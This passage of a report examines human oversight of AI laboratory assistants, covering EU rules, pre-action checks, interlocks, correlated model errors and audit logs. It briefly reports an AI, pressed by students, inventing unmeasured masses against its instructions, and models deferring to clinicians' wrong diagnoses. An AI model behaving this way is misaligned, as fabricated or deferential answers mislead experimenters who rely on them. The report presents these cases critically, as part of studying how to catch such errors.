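The EU's AI Act comes closer to the four conditions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time to react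 or explicitly protects an overseer from punishment for a needless stop.

An ordinary bench assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be a product regulated under product-safety law, or a safety component of one, or it can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of these uses. The list does not include telling an experimenter how long to incubate a sample.

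The same assistant could become high-risk if someone used it differently. Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, and for evaluating what students have learned. A headset that warns a technician about a wrong setting would probably not be covered, but it could well be if the employer also used its error counts to judge the technician. A teaching laboratory that graded students by the number of warnings they received would face the same question.

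AI built into equipment is a separate matter. Software that decides when a centrifuge must shut down could be a safety component of a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Its Articles 2 and 3 move the protection to the machinery rules, where the European Commission must add equivalent requirements. A chatbot that only advises someone how to set the centrifuge would normally not be a component of the machine.

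Article 2 exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group that builds its own headset software for its own experiments could plausibly rely on this. ChatGPT isn't exempt, because OpenAI didn't develop it only for research, and the Act's introductory text makes clear that using a general system in a laboratory doesn't exempt it. Smart glasses sold to both factories and research institutes wouldn't qualify either. Article 2 also exempts research and testing on an AI system before it reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The exemptions make little difference to oversight of most bench assistants, since Article 14 wouldn't apply to them anyway.

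Even for high-risk systems, the requirements don't apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament briefing attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

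### Europe's draft rules for medicine manufacturing

The strictest proposal on generative AI is Annex 22, which would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It could cover an operator who wears smart glasses while preparing a medicine, but it would not cover university lab work.

The consultation draft, *Annex 22*, comes from the European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors. It covers AI in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it would permit only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Setting a language model to give the least variable answers, as the APEX team did,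 would not make it acceptable, because the draft excludes such models by name.

In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure a generative model's output suits its purpose. A factory could therefore probably use a headset to train people on practice batches, but not to tell an operator how much of an ingredient to add to a real batch.

The draft also treats human review as something a company has to test. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it has to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. These requirements are much more demanding than a policy that tells users to be careful. They also partly answer the objection about blame, because a company that measures how well its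 reviewers perform may discover that the job is impossible.

Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The standard is fair, but Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes.

The draft's ban on generative models may not remain in the final version. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft (EMA, 2026), and industry groups asked it to allow such models in critical work under strict controls. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss what those controls might be. *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA page announcing the workshop, lists questions for experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

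*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission a final text. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, so companies can't yet tell whether the exclusion will remain.

### Rules inside universities and institutes

Most experimenters will encounter their own institution's rules long before any of these laws affect them. University policies on generative AI tend to focus on coursework, publications and confidential data. At the bench, older rules often matter more. For example, a cleanroom that bars phones and laptops also keeps chatbots out. An experimenter can still ask a chatbot in the corridor, write down the answer and follow it inside, where they can't ask a follow-up question.

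Rules about working alone may be easier to adapt. Many laboratories already forbid certain procedures at night unless a second person is present, because someone who gets hurt may need help. A laboratory could extend this rule to procedures that a beginner knows only from an AI. For less dangerous work, it could require a named person who has agreed to answer the phone. This would help the student with the trypsin more than a general instruction to verify AI output, as long as the person on call doesn't rely on the same chatbot for the answer.

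## Checks before an action is taken

A colleague on call can help with one doubtful step, but an experimenter can't phone about every value in a long protocol. Laboratories can also build checks into the work. A validation prompt is a request for the experimenter to confirm, enter or recalculate something before the next step. An interlock is a device or software rule that prevents an unsafe action until a condition is met. For example, a catch stops a centrifuge from starting with its lid open.

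### From a disclaimer to an interlock

This table ranks the main designs roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can catch | How habit defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer ("AI can make mistakes") | No particular error, though it tells new users that errors happen | People stop seeing it |
| "OK" button | A slip that is obvious on a second look | The finger presses before the eyes have read |
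| Typing the value read from the instrument | A wrong setting or a misread instruction | People copy the number from the instruction instead of the display |
| Independent recalculation | Wrong arithmetic, units or dilutions | People start from the given answer and work backwards |
| Comparison with an approved range | A value outside the range, whoever supplied it | Staff widen the range after each unnecessary stop |
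| Second person's check | Something the experimenter didn't know or notice | The second person trusts the first and signs |
| Interlock | An action that breaks a rule the machine can sense | Staff tape down the sensor or borrow a log-in |

The ranking reflects how hard it is to pass each check without thinking, but what the check compares matters just as much. Suppose a protocol calls for heating serum, the liquid part of blood, at 56 °C, and the AI tells the experimenter to use 65 °C. The experimenter sets the heating block to 65 and types 65 when prompted. If the software compares this entry with the AI's message, the numbers match and the check passes. The software must compare the entry with the approved protocol instead. It should also hide the expected value until the experimenter has typed something, or people will copy it.

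An approved range of 54 to 58 °C would catch this error, but one wide enough for every job the block does, 37 to 70 °C, would miss it. Recalculation wouldn't catch it, because the temperature can't be calculated from other numbers. Recalculation is useful for dilutions and centrifuge speeds, which a spreadsheet can work out from the bottle's label or the rotor's size.

### Clicking and retyping in hospitals

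Hospitals have tested the less demanding prompts on a larger scale than any laboratory could. A clinician ordering a drug or scan by computer may have the wrong patient's record open. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. They then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions.

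Three groups placed orders for patients, one of them without any check. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the checks for the other two. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. The other had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. Compared with no check, clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so typing was very probably better.

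The trial counted orders that a clinician withdrew and promptly placed for another patient, so it didn't include errors that nobody noticed. It also lasted only about six months, which may be too short for the effect to fade as clinicians got used to the check. Smaller projects had similar results. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer near misses during eight weeks of retyping, and cites a short-term fall of 30% in a study by Green and colleagues.

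Picking the right patient's record is similar to picking the right tube, so retyping would probably work better than clicking at the bench too. The size of the benefit is harder to predict. Typing is awkward in gloves, so an experimenter might have to scan the tube's label or say it aloud instead. More importantly, the clinicians knew who their patient was and only had to notice a slip. Retyping can't help a beginner who has carefully read the right display but doesn't know that the AI's value is wrong.

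Some checks don't interrupt anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* analysed more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph, a check that took no extra time. However, patients with photographs may have differed from the rest in other ways. A headset could similarly show a picture of the correct bottle beside the instruction. This would help the experimenter distinguish bottles that look different, but not identical tubes of clear liquid.

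### When a prompt is worth the time

The rule for checking AI advice needs another term when applied to prompts, because many prompts miss errors. A laboratory should stop the experimenter when:

chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a step has a 2% chance of error and a five-minute check would always catch the error. If an error would ruin a 240-hour experiment, the expected loss without the check is 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 hours, so the check is well worth doing. If an error would only mean spending an hour remaking a buffer, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so the check would take more time than it saves on average.

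With these figures, a five-minute check saves time on average when an error would waste more than 250 minutes, or a little over four hours. If the check catches only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to more than ten hours.

The loss also depends on when the experimenter would otherwise find the error. A bad buffer wastes an hour if someone discovers it on the shelf, but 240 hours if it goes into the long experiment. The best time for the prompt is therefore just before the experimenter adds the buffer, while they can still measure its acidity and throw it away. For an instrument, the best time is after the experimenter has entered the settings and before they press start.

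The chance of error is usually the hardest term to estimate. A laboratory's own failures are a better guide than intuition. For example, three failures in the last 50 runs would give a rough estimate of 6%. Hou and colleagues interviewed one scientist who imagined an assistant that would pop up and say, "Someone had a problem here at this step."

Adding prompts can also make experimenters less attentive to each one. Suppose a laboratory adds a prompt to the one-hour buffer, and experimenters get used to clicking through prompts and catch 95% of errors at the 240-hour step instead of all of them. The expected loss from that change is 0.05 × 4.8 hours, or 14.4 minutes, many times what the extra prompt could save. This is a good reason not to add prompts to harmless steps, even if a click seems to take no time.

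### Why injury needs a separate rule

The same rule leads to indefensible decisions if a laboratory converts injuries into hours. Suppose someone values a lost eye at 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing one during a step. The expected loss is 0.02 hours, or 1.2 minutes, so under the rule a two-minute check of the splash shield wouldn't be worth doing.

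One problem is that a lost eye can't be replaced the way a ruined experiment can be repeated. Another is that the person who is hurt may not be the one who benefits from the time saved. The risk estimate is also unreliable, since few laboratories have done any step often enough to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000, and at the higher risk the check would be worth the time it takes.

A laboratory should therefore first set minimum protections, such as a shield, a second person or an interlock, for serious hazards, and use the time rule only for what remains. It still has to set priorities because it can't check everything, but it can rank hazards by likelihood and severity without converting injuries into hours of work.

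### Checks that fail together

Adding a second check works well only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same errors, so that the second misses 60% of those the first missed, together they miss 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, and the second check has reduced missed errors by less than half.

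Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a second check of this dependent kind. The model has the same training and context as before, except that the context now includes its first answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors in their own output less often than the same errors from an outside source. This gap, which it calls the blind spot, averaged 64.5%. The models often had the knowledge to spot the error, because they corrected it when it seemed to come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes training methods that improve self-correction, so newer models may have a smaller gap.

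Pasting the answer into a new conversation and presenting it as a colleague's can also bias the check, because models defer to people. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult medical cases to eight models in 21 configurations. The models diagnosed each case alone, and again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting showed no measurable drop.

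Telling a model to ignore an answer it has already seen isn't enough to make its own answer independent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), the AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's "independent" list 48% of the time when the physician's answers were already in the conversation, compared with 3% when they weren't.

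The checker should therefore not see the first answer. An experimenter can open a new conversation, give the model the cell type, rotor and volume, and ask for the centrifuge speed. Ordinary software or a person can then compare the two numbers. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because the same model may make the same mistake twice.

A model from a different company is more independent, but less independent than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or are both highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right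 on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often discarded it.

Those were multiple-choice questions with only a few wrong options, so models asked for an incubation time might agree on the same wrong value less often. They could still share an error that is common in online protocols. The manufacturer's leaflet for the exact product, a spreadsheet and an instrument reading are much better second checks because they don't depend on what a language model has learned.

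### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Automation bias might be weaker if people had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. The physicians who used CORA did this, but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that junior specialists who also diagnosed each case first corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their mistakes after seeing the AI's view, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

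Neither result shows whether committing to an answer first helped. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly, with 70 physicians and up to six written cases each. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

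This makes sense if the AI is usually right. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so anything that made them keep their own answers could lower their scores. Commitment is more useful where the AI is weak or where one wrong answer would have serious consequences, and an average over six cases doesn't measure its value in those situations.

Other prompts make people think after they have seen the AI's proposal. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more demanding. However, participants thought a prompt asking what would happen if a step changed was more helpful. Using both prompts may have been no better than using neither.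 A laboratory that chose its prompts by staff preference might well choose a less effective one.

Requiring people to type a response to a warning doesn't always make the warning more effective. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested 150 people with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices while they planned a trip and prepared a presentation. Without warnings, people followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. Brief warnings at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the other two.

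Of these designs, a question about assumptions probably transfers best to the bench, because a protocol is also a plan that someone can review at a desk. Asking which rotor, cell type and bottle the protocol assumes would expose several of the errors that look right on paper. Writing down an expected speed before asking the assistant for one suits an experienced person, but a beginner often has no answer to write down. During live guidance, a headset that asked "What comes next?" forty times would become tedious, but it could ask before the two or three steps that can't be undone.

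### Second people, checklists and ignored alerts

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Nurses nearly always carried out the required double-checks, but rarely independently. The second nurse usually already knew what the first had concluded. These checks did no better than one nurse checking alone.

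This finding probably applies to laboratories too, because the same thing happens when one scientist reads a volume aloud and another nods. In an independent check, the second person would work out the volume from the protocol and the bottle before hearing the first person's number. That takes longer, so the laboratory should save it for steps where the time rule clearly supports it or where someone could get hurt.

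A laboratory can also give the second person information that the first didn't have. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes a ward for newborns where, during one period, nurses entered the drug orders and the software showed its dose warnings to the physician who countersigned them. A cleanroom could similarly show a supervisor the warnings about settings outside the approved range, so that the technician can't dismiss them alone. The supervisor would have to be available.

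The evidence on checklists is mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement at 101 Ontario hospitals that had to adopt checklists, where the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after. Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes could have affected either result. The hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered and received support, which may have made staff take the checklist more seriously.

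Checklists meant to improve people's thinking have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a mnemonic checklist that improved medical students' decisions on written cases, but also a study in which training students to question their first impression didn't reduce their errors. At the bench, a short list of things people can see, such as "rotor balanced" and "lid locked", seems more promising than a general reminder to watch for bias.

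Of the checks made before an action, frequent alerts have the worst record, because people often override them. A review of research on computerised prescribing (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They weren't always wrong to do so, because many alerts concerned risks that they already knew about or that didn't apply. But someone who has correctly dismissed nine alerts is less likely to read the tenth carefully. Live AI guidance could easily have the same problem, since even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when an experimenter makes few mistakes.

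Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe several ways to slow this decline. Changing a warning's appearance helps people keep noticing it. In one experiment, a design that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two or three times as likely to make an informed decision. People are also more likely to disregard a warning that arrives while they are busy with something else, so a headset could hold a minor warning until the experimenter puts down the pipette and interrupt immediately only when waiting would cause harm.

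### Interlocks and the ways around them

Unlike a prompt, an interlock doesn't depend on anyone reading a message. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes one for a laboratory robot. Before the robot carries out a command, software checks that the command is properly formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. If any check fails, the robot stops. For example, the software won't let the arm pick up a pH meter while it is holding a test tube.

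This works because the robot can act only through the software. A person can pick up the pH meter or the wrong bottle no matter what the headset displays. For human experimenters, interlocks work only on connected equipment, such as a plasma etcher that won't start until its settings match the approved recipe. They can't stop someone from adding the wrong liquid by hand, although a locked cabinet can keep the most dangerous liquids out of reach.

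People also get around restrictions that make their work harder. US guidance once recommended that hospital software limit clinicians to one open patient record at a time, to prevent mix-ups. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that a revision dropped this advice because a randomised trial and several other studies found that the restriction didn't reduce wrong-patient errors, and clinicians reported workarounds such as using a colleague's log-in. The trial was a fairly weak test, because clinicians who could open four records still placed most orders with only one open. The workarounds are therefore a more useful warning for laboratories.

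The lesson applies most to software locks on settings that people often have good reasons to change. If a scientist who needs 60 watts can't get past a 50-watt limit, someone will eventually share a supervisor's password, and the lock will then protect nobody. A quick, legitimate way to request an exception would help. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a centrifuge lid, since nobody has a good reason to open it while the rotor is spinning.

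### Checks built for laboratories

Developers have also tried to keep wrong values from reaching the experimenter. Few of these designs have been tested with users, and none of the tests described here measured whether the check itself reduced mistakes at the bench.

The simplest approach is to take every value from an approved protocol, which must be in a form that software can read. *Smart Glasses*, by Marquard, Porr and colleagues, splits the instruction to weigh out 5 grams of glucose into three steps: put a beaker on the balance, set the balance to zero, and add the glucose. The wearer confirms that the beaker is in place, and the software then zeroes the balance. Automating a step is often better than adding a prompt to it. But a typing error in the digital file would affect everyone who used it, so Marquard and colleagues recommend testing each new procedure, including whether the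 instruments respond as expected.

Lin and colleagues explain that when none of APEX's expert-prepared procedures fits a job, the planning agent searches online literature and writes a new one. The protection is therefore weakest for unfamiliar work, where the experimenter is also least likely to notice a wrong value. The beginners who did well with APEX were all doing standard jobs. A laboratory could require a named person to approve any newly written procedure before the headset displays it.

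*Bridging the Experimental Last Mile* (Miura, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learns some of a laboratory's tacit knowledge from video. Students recorded themselves doing powder X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals from the way a ground sample scatters X-rays. The AI turned the recordings into a manual that included details ordinary manuals can omit, such as hand techniques and the sounds that confirm a step has worked.

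The assistant has two safety layers. It answers from passages it looks up in that manual, and strict written instructions forbid it to go beyond them. Instructors judged its answers consistent with the guidance they expected, and it refused questions that the manual didn't cover. Experts rated its reports 3.25 out of 4 for usefulness and 4 out of 4 for safety. This is a promising proof of concept, but students supplied the videos, and the evaluation relied on the judgement of instructors and experts without measuring whether people who followed the advice made fewer errors. A manual based on recordings can also repeat bad habits from those recordings, so someone who knows the work needs to review it.

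Bailenson, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Explication and Classroom Field Study*, tested restricting an assistant's answers to course material, though in a course on virtual reality rather than a laboratory. Each week, students questioned an assistant until it gave a wrong answer. This assistant could use both the course material and the model's general knowledge. At the end, 89 students each picked their worst example and put the same question to a version that could use only the course material. They judged 69.7% of the original answers egregiously wrong, compared with 32.6% of the restricted ones.

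The comparison is biased towards the restricted version, because the students had chosen questions that the unrestricted version had already failed. The unrestricted version might also have done better if asked again. On 231 exam questions, the restriction lowered GPT-5's score from about 90% to between 84% and 87%. It could still be worthwhile in a laboratory, since an experimenter who gets no answer will ask a colleague, but one who gets an invented answer may use it on the sample. Nearly a third of the restricted version's answers to the students' difficult questions were still seriously wrong, however, so a link to an approved source doesn't prove that an answer is right.

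Written instructions to a model can also fail when users press it for an answer. In *Embodied inquiry with AI as facilitator* (2026), pairs of students investigated the behaviour of two cans with an AI instructed to guide their reasoning instead of giving answers. One pair demanded that it "just tell us" which can weighed more. The AI gave masses of 384 and 349 grams, which nobody had measured. The students' own figures were 355 and 341 grams. The study is small and its transcripts came from the AI, but experimenters who are short of time will make similar demands.

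Software outside the model could enforce the restriction more firmly. The model would choose a line in the approved protocol, and ordinary code would copy the number from that line to the display. A persistent user might still persuade the model to choose the wrong line, but the model couldn't present an invented number as an approved one.

The AI can say that it is unsure when the evidence is incomplete. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) found that first-person statements of uncertainty help reduce over-reliance. These statements are useful only if the AI expresses uncertainty more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If it hedges every answer, its warnings are no more informative than a general disclaimer.

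A measured record is a better basis for confidence than the model's own estimate. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks each claim against the measured reliability of the data behind it, then releases or withholds it. They tested the software on research data about perovskite solar cells, not on people at a bench. A bench version might report that a spin speed gave the right film thickness in 18 of the last 20 runs, which is much easier for an experimenter to interpret than "90% confident".

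Refusal is the last resort when no approved source supports an answer. It keeps the assistant from inventing a value, but the experimenter may be waiting with a sample that is warming up. A useful refusal would include what is missing, whether it is safe to pause and whom to call.

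## Logging what was advised and what was done

Some errors will get past every check, and by the time an experiment fails, the experimenter may not remember which number the AI gave or which one they typed. With a time-stamped log of the AI's advice, the person's actions and the instrument readings, a laboratory can trace an error to its source, find the other experiments it affected, and correct the protocol or the software. But a log can't prevent the first harm. If an assistant fails to mention that a tube from liquid nitrogen can explode, the log may protect only the people who thaw cells after the accident.

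### Notebooks, chat transcripts and logs

A laboratory notebook contains the experimenter's account of the purpose, method and results, often written from memory. A line such as "spun at 3,000 rpm" doesn't show whether the number came from a protocol, a colleague or a chatbot, and it may be the speed the experimenter meant to set rather than the speed the machine ran at.

A chat transcript records the questions and answers, but not what the person did next. In the Active Site trial, for example, Rodriguez and colleagues needed the participants' notebooks as well as their transcripts to find out which DNA components people had used.

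A useful log links the advice to the action and adds the instrument's own reading:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time and person | Shows whether a warning came before or after the mistake |
| Model and version | An update can change the answer to the same question |
| Question and context supplied | The advice may have been right for a different cell type or rotor |
| Advice given, word for word | People forget conditions such as "if the cells are still attached" |
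| Protocol version | Someone may have changed the value since |
| Instrument reading | The machine may have run at a setting nobody intended |
| Person's action and materials used | Wrong advice does no damage if nobody followed it |
| Any departure and its reason | Separates a slip from a deliberate correction |

*'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives an example of why a value needs this kind of context. The number 3.5 is meaningless unless the record also shows that it refers to milligrams of sodium chloride from batch 1234 and that J Smith recorded it on 1 July 2014.

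The context field should hold a copy of any document the AI consulted, because a link may later lead to a different version. The time field is reliable only if the clocks agree, which is why the MHRA guide recommends synchronising them. Otherwise, the log can suggest that a technician ignored a warning that actually appeared after the work had started. For example, suppose a headset displays a warning at 14:03:10 and an etching machine records a start at 14:03:20. If the machine's clock is 30 seconds fast, the etch began 20 seconds before the warning appeared.

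### Five failed batches

Suppose that in one month a cleanroom coats 24 batches of wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. Before each batch, a technician asks an AI assistant for the spin speed, and the right answer is always 3,000 rpm. In five batches, the film is about 20% too thick.

The thickness doesn't reveal the cause. Film thickness is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the speed, so spinning at 2,000 rpm makes the film about 22% too thick. Photoresist that has lost some of its solvent in the bottle can have the same effect. The log contains these entries, in which a lot is the manufacturer's production batch:

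| Batch | Model version | Product named in question | Speed advised (rpm) | Speed recorded by machine (rpm) | Photoresist lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (failed) | 1 | No | 2,000 | 2,000 | A |
| 9 (failed) | 1 | Yes | 3,000 | 2,000 | B |
| 14 (failed) | 1 | Yes | 3,000 | 3,000 | C |
| 23 and 24 (failed) | 2 | Yes | 2,000 | 2,000 | A |
| The other 19 | 1 | Yes | 3,000 | 3,000 | A |

Batch 4 failed because the technician didn't name the photoresist and the AI suggested a speed suited to a runnier product. In batch 9 the advice was right, but the technician mistyped it. In batch 14 the advised speed and the speed used were both right, and only the lot differed from the successful batches. The laboratory can confirm that lot C is bad by coating one wafer from it and one from lot A at the same speed.

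Before batches 23 and 24, the technician asked the usual complete question but got a different answer from a new model version. Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain this, because version 1 had answered the complete question correctly 21 times. Even if its true error rate were 13%, about the highest compatible with those results at 95% confidence, two wrong answers in a row would occur less than 2% of the time. If the supplier still offers version 1, the laboratory can send the saved question to both versions 20 times each and compare the answers.

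If the log had no machine readings, batches 9 and 14 would look the same, each with correct advice, a new lot and a thick film. The laboratory couldn't tell the typing mistake from the bad photoresist, so it might throw away lot B, which was fine, or go on using lot C. Without the model version, it also couldn't tell whether the mistakes in batches 23 and 24 were occasional ones by an unchanged model or the first of many by a changed one.

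The entries for the 19 successful batches are as important as those for the five failures. A laboratory that logged only its failures would notice that three of the five used lot A and might blame that lot, even though it was the only one the laboratory had good reason to trust.

Once the laboratory knows the causes, it can search the log for other work that used lot C or advice from version 2, including experiments that haven't produced a result yet. It can also fix each problem separately, for example by requiring the product name in every question and testing each new model version before anyone relies on it.

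### When the AI writes the record

APEX and LabOS both document the work automatically. Lin and colleagues show a summary that APEX wrote during photolithography, with entries such as "Expose time: ~6.2 s" and "Load indicator: Green On". When a user asked about an earlier etch, the software replied that the user had set the timer for 30 seconds in step 4, starting 1 minute and 21 seconds into the recording.

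A particular risk of AI-written records is that the AI may log what the protocol specifies instead of what happened. APEX uses the step it has predicted to interpret each camera frame, so a wrong prediction can affect both the live guidance and the record.

In the earlier example, the AI counts three washes when there were only two. The log will also list three, because it comes from the same history as the AI's count. If the experiment fails, an investigator who reads the log will find nothing missing. Asking the AI won't help either, because it will answer from that history too.

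Automatic summaries can also omit details an investigator needs. APEX keeps full detail on recent and relevant operations and condenses older ones that seem less relevant. This makes sense for live guidance, since the model can process only a limited amount of text, but the cause of a failure may well be something that seemed irrelevant at the time.

Neither team reports how accurate its automatic records are. Lin and colleagues give examples of correct entries and had an expert rate APEX's descriptions of single frames, but a record of a whole procedure can be wrong even if most of the frame descriptions are good. The nearest measurement for LabOS is the test of writing out a protocol from video. General models struggled, and Cong and colleagues report that their own trained models did better.

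As with warnings, a high overall accuracy could mislead. If an experimenter skips one of 40 steps, software that copies the protocol into the log gets 39 lines right, or 97.5%, but the wrong line is the one an investigator needs. A better test would have people depart from the protocol on purpose, then count how many departures appear in the log.

LabOS time-stamps and logs all its data streams, so an investigator may be able to go back to the video. Cong and colleagues also used it to record an experienced researcher putting genes into human stem cells with a virus, and they propose using the recording to coach a novice. A mistake in that recording could be taught to every trainee who followed it.

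The MHRA guide has rules for a similar situation, in which one person records the work of another who can't stop to write. The recorder has to write the record during the work. The record identifies both people, and the one who did the work countersigns it wherever possible. An approved procedure specifies which activities may be recorded this way.

These rules would work reasonably well for an AI. The log would label each entry written by a model and give the model's version, and the experimenter would confirm the entry. But someone who has to confirm 40 entries at the end of the day will probably approve them all, so it would be better to confirm only a few important steps, each soon after it is done. The log should also keep the instrument's reading, the AI's interpretation and any correction by the experimenter as separate entries. If the instrument transmits "100 W" and the AI writes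 "power set as required", an investigator can then see the conflict.

### Data-integrity principles

Laboratories that make or test medicines already have detailed rules for records. Many of these rules are based on the ALCOA principles, which are that a record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds that it should be complete, consistent, enduring and available, although the MHRA guide treats the two versions as equivalent.

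Under guidance from the inspectors' body PIC/S, an attributable record identifies the person or computer system that performed a task. A contemporaneous record is made as the work happens and includes "what influenced the decision at that time", so if a chatbot's answer led an experimenter to choose 2,000 rpm, that answer belongs in the record.

An AI that writes its entries during the work easily meets the requirement that records be contemporaneous, and does better than a notebook filled in that evening. The requirement that records be original is harder to meet, because the original is the first capture of the information. If a model writes a summary from video, the video is the original and the summary can't replace it. Accuracy is the weakest point, for the reasons above. The MHRA guide also warns that controls on data integrity don't guarantee the quality of the data, so a secure, complete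 and signed record can still contain the wrong volume.

### Electronic-record rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the main rule is 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997). It covers electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require, so it applies to a drug manufacturer's production records but not to most university research. Companies must keep a secure audit trail, which the computer generates and time-stamps whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry.

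Part 11 also distinguishes closed systems, where the people responsible for the records control access, from open systems, where they don't. Open systems need additional protection, such as encryption. An AI assistant on a supplier's server could well count as open if the supplier controls access to it.

The FDA issued further guidance on good manufacturing practice, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, after inspections found more lapses in data integrity.

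The European equivalent is Annex 11, the chapter on computerised systems in the EU's manufacturing guidelines for medicines. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on risk, whether a system needs an audit trail. A draft revision would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. The draft appeared on 7 July 2025 together with Annex 22, the proposed chapter on AI (ECA Academy, *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*, 2025).

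The draft of Annex 11, which PIC/S also published, requires the audit trail to show who made a change, what they changed, when and why. The system has to record this at the time, and no user may edit it. Several other clauses would be useful at any bench:

- Where possible, instruments should send critical data directly to other systems, so that nobody has to copy it by hand.
- When someone does type a critical value, the software should check that it is plausible.
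- Each person should have their own account, because a shared log-in makes it impossible to tell who did what.
- Somebody who was not involved in the work should review the audit trail, concentrating on the riskiest changes, since reading every entry may not be effective.

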